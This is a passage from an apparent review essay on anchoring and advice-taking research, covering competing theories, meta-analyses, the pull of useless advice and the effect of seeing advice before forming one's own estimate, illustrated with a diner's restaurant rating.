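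In the first of four studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers. They got a hint that the true length was above or below a given figure, the anchor, which was either half or double the truth. Some had two minutes for the whole list and the rest had no time limit. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer with high anchors than with low ones, but the gap was not significantly larger for people with the deadline. Those people finished in about half the time, although they did not report feeling more hurried. Because the hints gave the direction of adjustment, Simmons and colleagues would expect people to adjust in this case.

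The other three studies found no effect of time either, and all the studies together had 898 participants. In two of the three, people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, which is faster than typing a number, but the anchoring effect itself was mixed or absent. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the theory, though they still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising. They concede that experiments cannot rule out adjustment at some other speed, such as milliseconds. Their result also makes it less likely that slow adjustment explains why people in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues rejected more of the AI's wrong advice when they had more time.

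### Remembering what fits

Strack and Mussweiler's selective accessibility model explains anchoring without adjustment. To compare a target with an anchor, people consider whether the target might equal the anchor, which brings to mind facts that fit. Those facts are still easy to recall when people give their own estimate, so the estimate lands near the anchor. The model also explains why payment seldom helped, since people who aren't adjusting can't adjust further by trying harder.

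A diner who sees a 4.5-star rating asks herself whether her meal deserved it, and thinks of the excellent soup and the view. Suppose each good moment was worth 4 stars and each bad one 2. If she recalls equal numbers of both, she rates the meal 3.0. If the comparison with 4.5 makes her recall three good moments for every bad one, she rates it 3.5. She reports her memories honestly, but the rating she saw has skewed which ones she recalls.

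The model predicts that the pull depends on what the comparison was about. In Strack and Mussweiler's first experiment, students said whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than either 150 or 25 metres, depending on their group. Some then estimated its height and others its width. A second version used Cologne Cathedral. When both questions concerned the same dimension, the high-anchor group's answers were 1.75 standard deviations above the low-anchor group's (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average). When the dimension changed, the gap was 0.24. Facts about the gate's height are little help in estimating its width, but the numbers were the same in both cases, so they alone can't account for the result.

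In the second experiment, the effect reversed. Students compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C, and some of them then estimated the winter temperature in Hawaii. Those who had considered the warmer figure gave lower estimates for Hawaii. The researchers attribute this to people using facts about a very different object as a standard of comparison instead of as evidence.

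A third experiment timed 67 students as they compared a quantity with an anchor and then estimated it. They spent longer on the comparison when the anchor was plausible than when it was absurd, such as a length of 45,000 km for the river Elbe, but then gave their own estimate in about a third less time. This fits the idea that people recall facts during a serious comparison and use them again in their estimate. Yet the absurd anchors pulled estimates at least as strongly as the plausible ones, even though anyone can reject 45,000 km without thinking about the Elbe in particular.

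The first two experiments had only eight students in each group. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) later ran five experiments, reported in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, and found no evidence for selective accessibility in any of them. Four used a test that earlier researchers had treated as a signature of selective accessibility, and the fifth used a different method. They noted that anchoring itself remained remarkably robust, but they also thought the theoretical basis of some earlier tests was shaky.

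One piece of practical advice from the model is to list arguments against the anchor. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts moved less towards an anchor after doing this. The diner could write down what was wrong with the meal before choosing her stars. This may work even if the model is wrong, since a list of faults also gives her a reason to adjust further down from 4.5.

### A distorted scale

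In both accounts so far, the anchor changes what people believe about the target. Frederick and Mochon (2012) proposed that it changes only how they use the response scale. A number looks smaller next to a larger one. The diner's opinion of the meal has not changed, but a 3.0 looks harsh beside a 4.5, so she expresses the same middling opinion as a 3.5.

This theory predicts that the target of the comparison hardly matters, as long as it belongs to a similar category and the scale is the same. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) reviews the support for it. Estimating a raccoon's weight affects a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, while estimating a tricycle's weight does not. Comparing an anchor with the price of a GPS device moves people's estimate of a camera's price about as much as comparing it with the camera's price.

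The theory also implies that the distortion is temporary, because each new number on the scale should replace the last. Bahník tested this with 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Nusle Bridge, participants watched three spinning digits stop at a random number from 1 to 1,000, then said whether the object was larger or smaller than that number of metres. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

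The old anchors still affected estimates, which rose by about 23 metres for every 100 metres that an object's anchor rose. The previous object's anchor had no clear effect. These results make a temporary change in the scale an unlikely main cause of classic anchoring. They don't quite refute scale distortion, because people may have recalled the anchors or treated each object as having its own scale. Bahník thinks the theory better explains a smaller effect, the influence of one estimate on the next estimate of a different object. For the diner, that would mean that rating a splendid restaurant at 5 makes her a little more generous to the next one.

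### Any number at all

A recently seen number may be the first that comes to mind when people need one. This explanation, called numeric priming, requires no comparison and no connection between the number and the question, so a bus ticket with 4.5 on it could raise the diner's rating.

Psychologists call numbers that people merely see or copy out incidental anchors, and some early studies found that these can shift estimates. Strack and Mussweiler mention a 1996 study in which people's estimates moved after they had copied out five pages of numbers. In a 2008 experiment by Critcher and Gilovich, people saw a picture of a football player and judged how likely the player was to make a particular tackle in the next game. They gave higher likelihoods when the number on the shirt was 94 than when it was 54.

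Later research has found little or no such effect. A much larger replication of the football experiment found a negligible difference of 0.04 standard deviations. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reanalysed the published studies and found an effect close to zero after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. Röseler and other colleagues also tried twice, and failed, to reproduce an earlier result that used numbers flashed on a screen too briefly for people to notice.

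The exception in the reanalysis was an auction of 1,477 classic cars, where the price of one car had a small effect on the bidding for the next. But bidders were watching that price, and it was for another classic car.

### Taking the number as a hint

In ordinary conversation people mention numbers for a reason, so if a friend asks whether a restaurant deserves more or less than 4.5 stars, the diner may assume that the right rating is close to 4.5. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares this with aliens asking a captive whether they built a machine more or less than 40 million years ago. The captive knows nothing about the machine and would be foolish to ignore the number. In this account the diner is weighing evidence, as described in the previous section, and if she makes a mistake, it is assuming that the number is informative.

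The account predicts that an anchor will move people further when they know little about the question. The essay notes this pattern, with an anchor having a huge effect on guesses about how many babies are born each day and a small one on guesses about the distance from San Francisco to New York. But the adjustment theory predicts the same, because a wider range of values seems acceptable to people who know less.

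Numbers that can't be hints make a better test, but experiments with them have given conflicting results. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered much more. A 2010 replication by Bergman and colleagues found much the same. Two other replications, one with 79 students in Los Angeles and one with bottles of wine, used dice that participants could see, and found a weak effect or none.

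The essay gives two possible explanations for the difference. One is the use of dice, since nobody could mistake a dice roll for a hint. The other is that participants in Los Angeles named selling prices rather than buying prices. The second explanation seems unlikely, because Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who ran the Los Angeles experiment, reported very weak effects for both kinds of price in a passage Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*.

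Other evidence goes against the hint account. Bahník's participants watched the digits spin, yet their estimates still moved towards the number, as did those of people who had watched the wheel of fortune. Nobody can have taken 45,000 km as a serious suggestion for the length of the Elbe. About a third of the people in Chapman and Johnson's (1999) social security experiment said they thought the number was informative, but the correlation between number and answer was a quarter as strong in that group as among the rest.

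The kind of question may explain part of the conflict. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, observe that anchoring is robust for factual estimates, while studies of what people would pay have given inconsistent results. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) pooled the results of 53 such studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that anchors do on average move the prices people name. A star rating is more like a valuation than an estimate of a river's length, so the factual experiments may overstate how far an irrelevant number would move a diner's rating.

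### What the pooled evidence shows

The largest meta-analysis of anchoring is Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, published in *Management Science*. It covers 2,601 effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.765 to 0.884.

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers, with a small correction for small samples. If diners' ratings of one restaurant have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, a g of 0.825 would mean that people who saw a high score rated the restaurant 0.66 stars higher on average than people who saw a low one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 80 per cent of the high-score group would be above the low-score group's average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

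Dividing by the spread of answers lets researchers combine studies of river lengths, prices and prison sentences. But unlike the anchoring index, g doesn't measure how far answers moved towards the anchor, so it can rise even when they move less. The Many Labs project repeated a classic anchoring study with about 5,000 people and reported a larger effect size than the original, but the LessWrong essay found that the gaps between the groups' actual answers were smaller. The answers may have been less spread out, or the two teams may have calculated the effect differently.

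The effect also varies a great deal between studies. Schley and Weingarten put the heterogeneity at 93.73 per cent, which means that nearly all the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The narrow confidence interval describes the average across all these situations, and the effect in any one of them may well differ from 0.825. The average stayed large after a correction for extensive publication bias.

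Anchoring effects were smaller or absent for incidental numbers, random numbers and anchors from another dimension, such as a height before a question about width. They were also smaller when people had incentives for accuracy, experimenters tried to correct the bias, or the anchor came with information about direction.

Comparisons between studies can mislead, though, because studies that pay for accuracy may differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes an experiment with 1,968 participants that deliberately varied many of these features. Anchors pulled estimates less when they were less informative about the answer or came with an attempt to reduce the bias. They pulled more when they were more extreme or when people had to keep something else in mind while estimating. Incentives had little or no effect. This result conflicts with the meta-analysis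 but probably deserves more trust, since the experiment varied the incentives itself. It also fits the claim by Simmons and colleagues that incentives help only people who know which way to adjust.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* interprets the results as favouring adjustment and "noise" accounts, in which an anchor moves people more when their own estimates are less settled. The results fit selective accessibility less well. Adjustment explains which anchors are strong better than competing accounts do, but its most direct prediction about how people get from anchor to answer failed in the time-pressure tests. No single process explains all the results, and more than one may be at work in the same judgement.

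### Whether some people are easier to anchor

Researchers have looked for links between susceptibility to anchoring and traits such as intelligence and narcissism, but their findings contradict one another. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) suggest that unreliable measurement may explain this. They gathered 41 studies, with 9,825 participants, in which each person answered at least two anchoring questions, and checked whether people who stayed close to the anchor on one question also did so on the others.

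How strongly an anchor affected a person on one question hardly predicted how strongly it affected them on another. The average correlation between questions was 0.126, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and researchers usually want at least 0.3. With a correlation of 0.126, a test would need about 17 questions to reach the customary minimum for reliability, but the typical study had six. The few studies with high correlations were flawed in a different way, because the people who seemed easy to anchor were mostly people who gave large numbers for everything.

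Anchoring can have a strong average effect on a group even when its size can't be used to tell individuals apart. Anchors may move everyone about equally, a person's susceptibility may change from one moment to the next, or susceptibility to anchoring may not be a trait at all.

In advice-taking, by contrast, a person's weight of advice is consistent across questions. Röseler, Weber and colleagues left such experiments out because the judge's own first estimate acts as a second anchor, so the measure reflects how much a person favours outside opinions over their own. We can therefore describe someone as leaning on advice, but there is no good evidence for describing anyone as easily anchored in general.

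### Why a rating is a strong anchor

The theories differ on the process, but the evidence is fairly consistent that numbers pull hardest when they seem relevant to the question. A player's shirt number has almost no effect on how people judge a tackle. A height shifts an estimate of height much more than an estimate of width. Random numbers affect estimates in some experiments but not in others, and their average effect is smaller than that of relevant numbers.

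When a person rates a restaurant, an adviser's rating is for the same restaurant, uses the same five-star scale, and comes from someone who has presumably eaten there. A public average for the restaurant has these properties too. A seller's overall rating of 4.8 has fewer of them, so it should pull a customer's rating of a kettle less than a 4.8 for the kettle itself would.

A friend's rating of 4.5 is relevant to the judgement and so worth taking into account, which makes a strong pull from it weaker evidence of error than the same pull from a wheel of fortune. To separate trust from anchoring, an experimenter has to remove the rating's value as evidence while keeping everything else about it the same, then measure how far people still move towards it.

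## Why advice known to be useless still moves people

Suppose the diner's friend says 4.5 stars, then admits that she has never eaten at the restaurant and made the number up. The friend's rating is no longer evidence of the restaurant's quality. If the diner would have given her meal 3.0 and now gives it 3.2, something other than good information has changed her rating.

For years, researchers on advice looked mainly for the opposite mistake. Judges usually give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, a pattern called egocentric discounting. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, describes it as one of the field's most robust findings. Novices and experts both do it, even when they get feedback on their performance. This may be because judges know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's, or because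 they overrate themselves. Useless advice deserves no weight, and either tendency ought to protect judges from giving it any.

### Intended and unintended movement

A judge may move towards a number deliberately, because she thinks it is informative. She may also move further than she intends, through the anchoring processes described in the previous section. The weight of advice does not distinguish deliberate movement from anchoring, so much of the movement that *Stuck on Suggestions* attributes to anchoring may be deliberate.

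People may also follow advice deliberately without believing it, and Treffenstädt collects several suggested reasons. Harvey and Fischer proposed in 1997 that judges give poor advice a token weight because an adviser they ignore may stop helping. Soll and Larrick suggested in 2009 that people may take even low-quality advice from a respected expert because of a social norm. The diner might add a fifth of a star to avoid snubbing her friend. To measure only the unintended influence of advice, an experimenter therefore has to remove any sense of obligation to the adviser as well as any reason to believe the advice.

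### Random numbers as advice

Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (the overuse of invalid advice), gave judges numbers that a computer had supposedly generated at random and told them that the numbers had no validity. Judges gave a lot of weight to advice from supposedly competent advisers, and they could not completely disregard the random numbers either.

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges estimated quantities and received advice that was described to them as useless. The judges still moved systematically towards the advice, and the movement remained after the researchers controlled for intentional use. For example, if a judge means to move 5% of the way towards the advice but moves 15%, the other 10 percentage points are unintended. Politeness or a conscious hunch that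 the advice might be good can't explain this unintended movement, because either would lead her to use the advice on purpose.

Schultze and colleagues attribute this remainder to anchoring, and found that it did not depend on the quality of the advice. Better advice moved people more only because they chose to use it more. This helps explain how the same judges can underuse good advice and overuse bad advice. The table below uses invented weights for a judge who deliberately gives advice 60 per cent of the weight it deserves and is drawn a further tenth of the way towards any number.

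| Adviser | Weight deserved | Weight intended | Pull of the number | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the judge | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Typical error twice the judge's | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The judge gives a good adviser too little weight, a mediocre one about the right amount and a useless one too much. An experimenter who tested only good advisers would see egocentric discounting and miss the anchoring. With good advisers, anchoring makes the judge more accurate because it partly offsets the discounting.

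Schultze and colleagues warn that people who can't ignore useless advice may become less accurate, by an amount that depends on how inaccurate the advice is. Suppose a student's estimates of flight distances typically miss by 100 km, and he hears random numbers that typically miss by 1,000 km. If he moves a tenth of the way towards them, his typical error rises to about 135 km, assuming that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the numbers missed by less than about 435 km, the same shift would make him slightly more accurate than ignoring them. A small automatic pull does harm only when the number is much worse than the judge's own guess. Most numbers that people meet while making an estimate are better than that. In Collins's example, a buyer starts from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusts for an extra bedroom.

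### The same number as advice or as an arbitrary anchor

Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, gave people the same information described either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. The arbitrary number would have no effect if people fully separated the two, and the same effect as advice if they could not separate them at all.

In their four experiments, arbitrary anchors got less weight than advice but still had a systematic effect on final judgements. If people moved 0.35 of the way towards a number described as advice and 0.10 of the way towards the same number described as arbitrary, the difference of 0.25 would estimate how much they deliberately used the advice, and the 0.10 would estimate the pull of the number alone. This subtraction assumes that the pull is equally strong under both descriptions, as Schultze and colleagues concluded it was for advice of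 differing quality.

Hütter and Fiedler also found that how much people used the number was related to how confident they felt, but only when the number was advice. The researchers infer that people didn't regard the arbitrary anchors as informative. If so, people correctly recognised the anchors as worthless but still failed to keep them from influencing their answers. They seem to have had some metacognitive ability, meaning an ability to assess their own knowledge and reasoning, but to have been unable to act on it.

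It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer. This counts against politeness as the main reason for following it, since few people worry about offending a computer. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise cites recent evidence suggesting that people use advice from algorithms and chatbots as much as advice from humans. In the experiments, it did matter whether the advice was about the item that people were judging, which Hütter and Fiedler call its "aboutness". A friend's 4.5 for this restaurant should therefore move the diner more than the same friend's 4.5 for the café next door.

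### Experts with bad evidence

Outside experiments, useless advice is usually a number offered in good faith but produced by a bad method, and the judge has to notice the flaw without being told. *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice* (Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues, 2019) studied this with health risks, such as the probability that a drug addict has HIV. Participants read short descriptions of the samples that one or two experts had used for their estimates. Some samples were valid and others were seriously biased.

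A biased sample can produce an absurd estimate. To learn what share of drug addicts have HIV, a researcher should sample addicts and count the infections. If the researcher instead recruits equal numbers of people with and without HIV and then looks at the addicts among them, the estimate will be far too high, because half the sample was chosen for having HIV.

Participants' own estimates moved strongly towards the experts' figures whether the samples were valid or biased. When the researchers showed the same people both valid and invalid advice to make the contrast clear, they still relied on both. Participants who believed the advice was not valid also relied on it, as did those who had been fully debriefed about the invalid advice. Advice from lay people had a similar influence to advice from experts, and participants' skill with numbers did not account for the results.

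Fiedler and colleagues call this failure metacognitive myopia, meaning that people attend to the estimate and neglect how the adviser arrived at it. It looks worse than what Hütter and Fiedler found, where labelling a number arbitrary did lower the weight people gave it. The two results fit together if people respond more readily to a plain statement that a number is arbitrary than to a flaw they have to work out from a description. But an estimate from a biased sample isn't quite a random number. Someone who has no idea how common HIV is among addicts could reasonably infer something from it, for instance that the risk is not negligible.

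### A prediction game

Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, wanted to study anchoring in people who cared about their answers. They ran an experiment inside Play the Future, a phone game whose players forecast things like the weather, share prices and flight times for points. Over about a month in 2018, 549 players made some 13,000 predictions on 62 questions. The players did not know that their usual game included an experiment.

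One question asked how long a flight from Toronto to Paris would take on Thursday. Every player saw that it had taken 6 hours 36 minutes the previous Thursday. Players could then unlock another hint with a key, which the game renewed free every four hours. The researchers had randomly split players into two groups, each with a different true hint. One group's hint was the longest flight time in a ten-day period, 6:51, and the other's was the shortest, 6:23.

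The experiment's average anchoring index was 0.61, which means that two hints 28 minutes apart would put the two groups' median forecasts about 17 minutes apart. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49 when they introduced the index in 1995. Yasseri and Reher suggest that their own figure was higher because the hints described past values of what players were predicting, in the same units.

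Some of the movement toward the hint was reasonable, although the researchers attribute the effect to irrational reliance on it. A player who expected 7:30 and learned that no recent flight had taken longer than 6:51 had good reason to lower his forecast. The researchers acknowledge that the hints had to be relevant to keep players interested, and that players may have valued them more because they had spent a key. The 0.61 therefore includes sensible use of evidence and is weak evidence of how far people follow a number they know to be useless.

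In eight questions, everyone saw an irrelevant hint, and players generally noticed that it was irrelevant. They became more cautious as the hints became more extreme. As the gap between the high and low hints grew, the gap between the two groups' forecasts grew too, but by less and less. Players given extreme hints also disagreed more with one another, because some followed the number while others moved back towards less extreme values.

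The hints had about the same effect on occasional and frequent players, on men and women, and on players with good and poor records. However, the researchers measured that effect by how far each person's forecast lay, in either direction, from the median forecast of players without the extra hint. A player who held an unusual opinion would score as highly as one who had followed the hint.

For another 12 questions, the researchers replaced the facts with invented forecasts. Players predicting the closing share price of the auction house Sotheby's saw that it had closed at $59.06 the previous Tuesday. Those who unlocked the extra hint learned that "Sally", from the game's team, predicted either $60.31 or $57.81. These predictions consistently moved players more than the true facts did, relative to the gap between the hints. Players who saw the same prediction also agreed more closely with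 one another. Yasseri and Reher think the "authority" label made the numbers more persuasive.

The comparison doesn't show this, because the two kinds of hint differed in more than their source. Sally's $60.31 answers the question directly, whereas players have to work out what last Tuesday's highest price implies about next Tuesday. Players can also tell that a hint labelled the highest or lowest value is extreme, while a forecast is supposed to be the most likely value. The questions were different too. Based on Hütter and Fiedler's finding about aboutness, a number that answers the question should have a stronger pull, whoever supplied it. To measure the effect of Sally's name, the researchers would have to give some players $60.31 as her prediction and others the same number as an unsigned prediction. They recommend further work that attributes the same number to different sources.

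Players also did not know that Sally's numbers were worthless. They had no way to check, and someone who works for a prediction game might well be good at predictions, so their misplaced trust in her was not unreasonable.

### Numbers from a group

Sally was one person, but many of the numbers people see come from a crowd. Meub and Proeger (2015), in *Anchoring in social context*, compared an anchor based on other participants' estimates with a neutral one. They paid participants for unbiased answers and gave them feedback on their performance. Alpha Architect (2014), an investment firm, describes the task on its blog. Participants estimated a value from a formula, which was longer for some of them and so took more mental effort. The task included a random component, so the other participants' estimates gave no useful information.

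Participants nevertheless moved towards the group's number, and by more than towards the neutral one. The bias grew when the task was harder, and they learned only a little from the feedback. Meub and Proeger found that differences in how relevant the anchors seemed did not account for the extra pull, which counts against the explanation that people assumed the other participants knew something. An earlier version of the paper, *An experimental study on social anchoring* (2014), attributes the extra pull to pressure to conform. A diner who sees that everybody else gave 4.5 may feel awkward about entering 3.0, even if she knows they were rating the previous chef's cooking.

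Other people's numbers may influence a person more or less depending on what she thinks of those people. Reis, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Anchoring in a Social Context*, argue that people examine others' reasoning more critically than their own. The researchers therefore expect an anchor to have less effect when it comes from someone the judge considers less knowledgeable than herself. For example, a diner might move her rating towards the average from experienced reviewers but ignore the same average from teenagers.

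In *The anchoring-bias in groups*, De Wilde and colleagues (2018) ran three studies bearing on whether groups resist anchors better than individuals do. Cooperative groups moved towards the anchors, but the effect was weaker when members were competing or when the group had to account for how it reached its decision. The researchers also tested whether an anchor shapes each member's opinion early on or skews the information that members share in discussion. They found evidence only for the first. If that is right, two friends who both see the 4.5 before discussing their meal are already leaning towards it when they start to talk.

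*Are groups 'less behavioral'?* (2017) found that groups showed less anchoring than individuals on questions of fact, though still some. Groups were as biased as individuals on probability estimates and on prices. One member of a group may know a fact and convince the others, but nobody can look up what a bottle of wine is worth to them. Star ratings are more like prices than facts in this respect, so discussing a meal may do little to correct for a score that everyone at the table has seen.

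### Do judges believe that the advice is useless?

The strongest objection to this evidence is that participants may not believe what experimenters tell them, and may take even a "random" number as a hint. Schultze found some support for this in his thesis, where participants overused random numbers partly because they thought the numbers had some validity. He attributed the rest of the overuse to a process like the one in the selective accessibility model.

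A judge who suspects that supposedly random advice might be informative has reason to move slightly towards it. Suppose she thinks there is a one in five chance that the number is a careful estimate by someone as accurate as she is, and a four in five chance that it is worthless. She should move halfway towards it in the first case and not at all in the second, so her best estimate, which averages the two, is a tenth of the way towards the number. A judge who moves that far may be reasoning correctly from a false suspicion.

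Schultze and colleagues (2017) controlled for intended use, which accounts for judges who suspect that the advice is informative after all and knowingly act on that suspicion. It works less well for judges who think the number looks about right and become surer that the answer is near it, without regarding this as using the advice. Hütter and Fiedler's data on confidence help with this problem. If people had in fact treated arbitrary anchors as weak advice, their use of the anchors should also have been related to their confidence, and it wasn't. But a weak relationship is hard to detect, and people moved less towards the arbitrary anchors in the first place.

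The experiments by Fiedler and colleagues test the role of belief directly, because some participants said the advice was invalid and others learned this in a debriefing. However, the advice may still have carried a little information. The same problem affects a well-known study of American court judges, which *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes. Judges who read about a serious injury awarded an average of $1,249,000. Those who first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case for falling short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court awarded an average of $882,000. The minimum has no bearing on what an injury is worth, but the request implied that somebody thought the claim was small, and a judge could have taken that as a hint.

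In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave legal experts a criminal case and a demand for a particular sentence. The experts' own sentences moved towards the demand when it came from an irrelevant source, when the researchers told them it was random, and when they had set it themselves by throwing dice. Experience and expertise did not reduce the effect. Experts who had thrown the dice themselves could hardly have suspected that the result was a disguised expert opinion, although they may still have felt that the researchers expected them to take it into account.

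Dice rolls had little or no effect in the pricing studies, however, so the unintended influence of useless advice seems real but small, and it probably varies with the kind of judgement. Schultze and colleagues found it when people estimated quantities, so it is unclear how much a friend's made-up rating of 4.5 would change a diner's own rating of a meal she has just eaten.

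## Whether the adviser's number comes before or after one's own, and how long its effect lasts

If a diner settles on 3.0 stars before her friend says 4.5, either number could act as an anchor. In most experiments on advice, participants make their own estimate first, then adjust it towards the advice, usually too little. If the diner hears her friend's rating first, she starts from 4.5 and adjusts towards her own impression of the meal.

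The order alone could therefore change her rating. Suppose she always moves a third of the way from the number she starts with to the other one. If she starts from her own 3.0, she ends at 3.5. If she starts from her friend's 4.5, she ends at 4.0. Her friend's rating gets a weight of 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, although she trusts her friend equally in both. Real people adjust less consistently than this, but experiments do find that order matters.

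### Why judges hold on to their own estimate

*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports that judges typically move only 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards advice, although an equally accurate adviser's estimate deserves half the weight. This figure is an average of different responses. Soll and Larrick found that judges often split the difference, sometimes adopt the advice and very often keep their first estimate unchanged. An account of this underweighting, known as egocentric discounting, therefore mainly has to explain why so many judges don't move at all.

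One possible explanation for why judges favour their own estimates is that they anchor on their first estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt this because judges in their later experiments favoured some opinions over others without having written down a number. But a judge who knows that the food is a bowl of rice may silently form an estimate, which could also be an anchor. Trouche and colleagues object that anchoring usually fades quickly, while judges still favour their own estimates after several other tasks. That objection has weakened since 2018, because Bahník's participants were still moving towards numbers they had seen twelve questions earlier.

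Another possible explanation is that people know the reasons for their own judgement but not for the adviser's. The diner remembers the cold soup that led her to 3.0, but she doesn't know why her friend said 4.5, so her own rating seems better supported. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, note that judges rely more on advice when they know less about the question or find it harder, as this explanation predicts. They also reasoned that judges who lack support for someone else's opinion would look for it. In two of their experiments, judges estimated the calories in a dish, saw one piece of advice, and could then ask for as many more estimates as they liked. They asked for more when the advice was far from their own estimate, and gave advice more weight when they had collected more of it.

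Trouche and colleagues tested this explanation by asking 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showing them each answer again beside one from "another participant" and letting them revise. On the sixth country, the researchers presented each person's own earlier answer as the advice and a made-up number as the person's own answer. If people hold on to their estimates because they remember good reasons for them, they should have preferred the advice. The 76 people who didn't report noticing the swap instead favoured the number they believed was theirs, and three more experiments gave the same result.

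People might instead invent reasons for whichever answer is labelled as theirs. Inventing reasons takes time, however, and time pressure in one of the experiments did not make people more willing to change their answers. Neither result rules out that reasons play some part. Someone who drags a slider to 68 for Brazil may have had little reason to choose that number, whereas the diner has just eaten the soup and may rely on her reasons much more.

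Judges may also favour their own estimates because they overrate themselves. Soll and Mannes found that judges do overrate themselves, but still favoured their own estimates after the researchers accounted for this. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel add that judges who merely felt superior would have no reason to give better advice more weight, which judges do. Pride in one's own consistency is also an unlikely cause in these experiments, because people answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy.

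Trouche and colleagues favour an explanation they call vigilant conservatism. Because advisers have interests of their own, people may have evolved to discount what others tell them unless they have some reason to believe it. This explains the purpose of discounting, so it could be true alongside any of the other explanations. It predicts that trust and good arguments should reduce discounting, and both do. But the reasons account also predicts the effect of arguments, since an argument gives the judge access to the adviser's reasons. The support for vigilant conservatism is largely evidence against other explanations, and that evidence comes from experiments that used a narrow set of questions with little at stake.

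### Keeping one's own opinion out

If a first estimate holds judges back, they might do better without one. In the first calorie experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, judges who saw only a letter in place of the food's name, and so made no first estimate, were off by 66.0 calories on average, compared with 76.2 for judges who had made one.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel then asked whether writing down a first estimate had caused the larger errors. In a second experiment, 89 people saw six opinions without first giving an estimate, and half also saw the food's name. Those who saw the name missed by 76.0 and the others by 66.1, almost exactly as before. Knowing what the food was seems to have been enough to make judges favour the opinions that matched their own hunch.

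In the third experiment, with 92 people, judges estimated a food's calories from five anonymous opinions, then learned the food's name and could revise. They changed about 80 per cent of their estimates, and by a lot, but their average error rose only from 63.9 to 66.2 calories. The average error was 78.2 for judges who had known the name from the start. Forming a view from the advice first apparently kept judges from relying too heavily on their own knowledge.

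Judges did not realise that it had helped them not to know which food they were judging. In the first experiment, those who didn't know the food put their chance of being within 15 per cent of the truth at 47 per cent, against 56 per cent for those who did. In the third experiment, learning the name raised judges' confidence from 44 to 60 per cent without making them more accurate.

Few people can hide the question from themselves, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that their procedure may be hard to apply in realistic settings. A milder approach is to imagine being someone else. In another paper, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that judges asked to take another person's perspective weighted the opinions more equally and made more accurate estimates than judges who answered as themselves.

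These results depend on the judge's own opinion being no better than anyone else's. When judges have already seen five other opinions, adding their own improves accuracy very little, and those who favour their own lose more accuracy than they gain. A diner choosing a restaurant she has never visited is in that position, and would do well to rate it from the reviews before looking at photographs of the food. Once she has eaten there, her own opinion deserves nearly all the weight.

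### Seeing the advice first

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared the two orders directly in five studies. Some participants formed a judgement, saw advice and could then revise, while others saw the advice before forming any opinion. When the advice was a typical opinion, fewer people in the second group than in the first finished close to it, even though the second group had started from it.

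*Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one experiment in which 605 people taking an online survey guessed the age of a person in a photograph, with a small bonus for getting within three years. Half saw the advice before the photograph, and half guessed before seeing the advice. The researchers told participants that the advice was another survey taker's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate pool of people. Participants who saw the advice first had less confidence in it than those who guessed first, and they tended to settle a little above or below it. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect.

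An invented example shows how seeing advice before making a guess can leave fewer people near the advised number. Five people guess the age of a person in a photograph, and the advice is 40. On their own, they would guess 33, 39, 40, 41 and 48. If they guess first, the middle three keep their guesses because the advice is close to them, and the other two ignore the advice because they find it implausible. Three of the five therefore finish within a year of 40. If they see the 40 first, they have no guess for it to confirm, so each person decides that the face looks somewhat younger or older than 40 and adjusts. They might finish at 36, 38, 42, 43 and 44. These answers are less spread out because they all started from 40, but none is within a year of it.

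Two further studies support this account. Participants who saw advice first judged it less favourably and were more likely to look for additional cues, and their lower confidence in the advice statistically accounted for the push-away effect. The effect also appeared in a classic anchoring task when the anchor was the median answer. The selective accessibility model does not easily explain this, because asking whether the person is 40 should bring to mind the features that suggest 40. The idea that people adjust from the number fits better, although it failed in the experiments with time limits.

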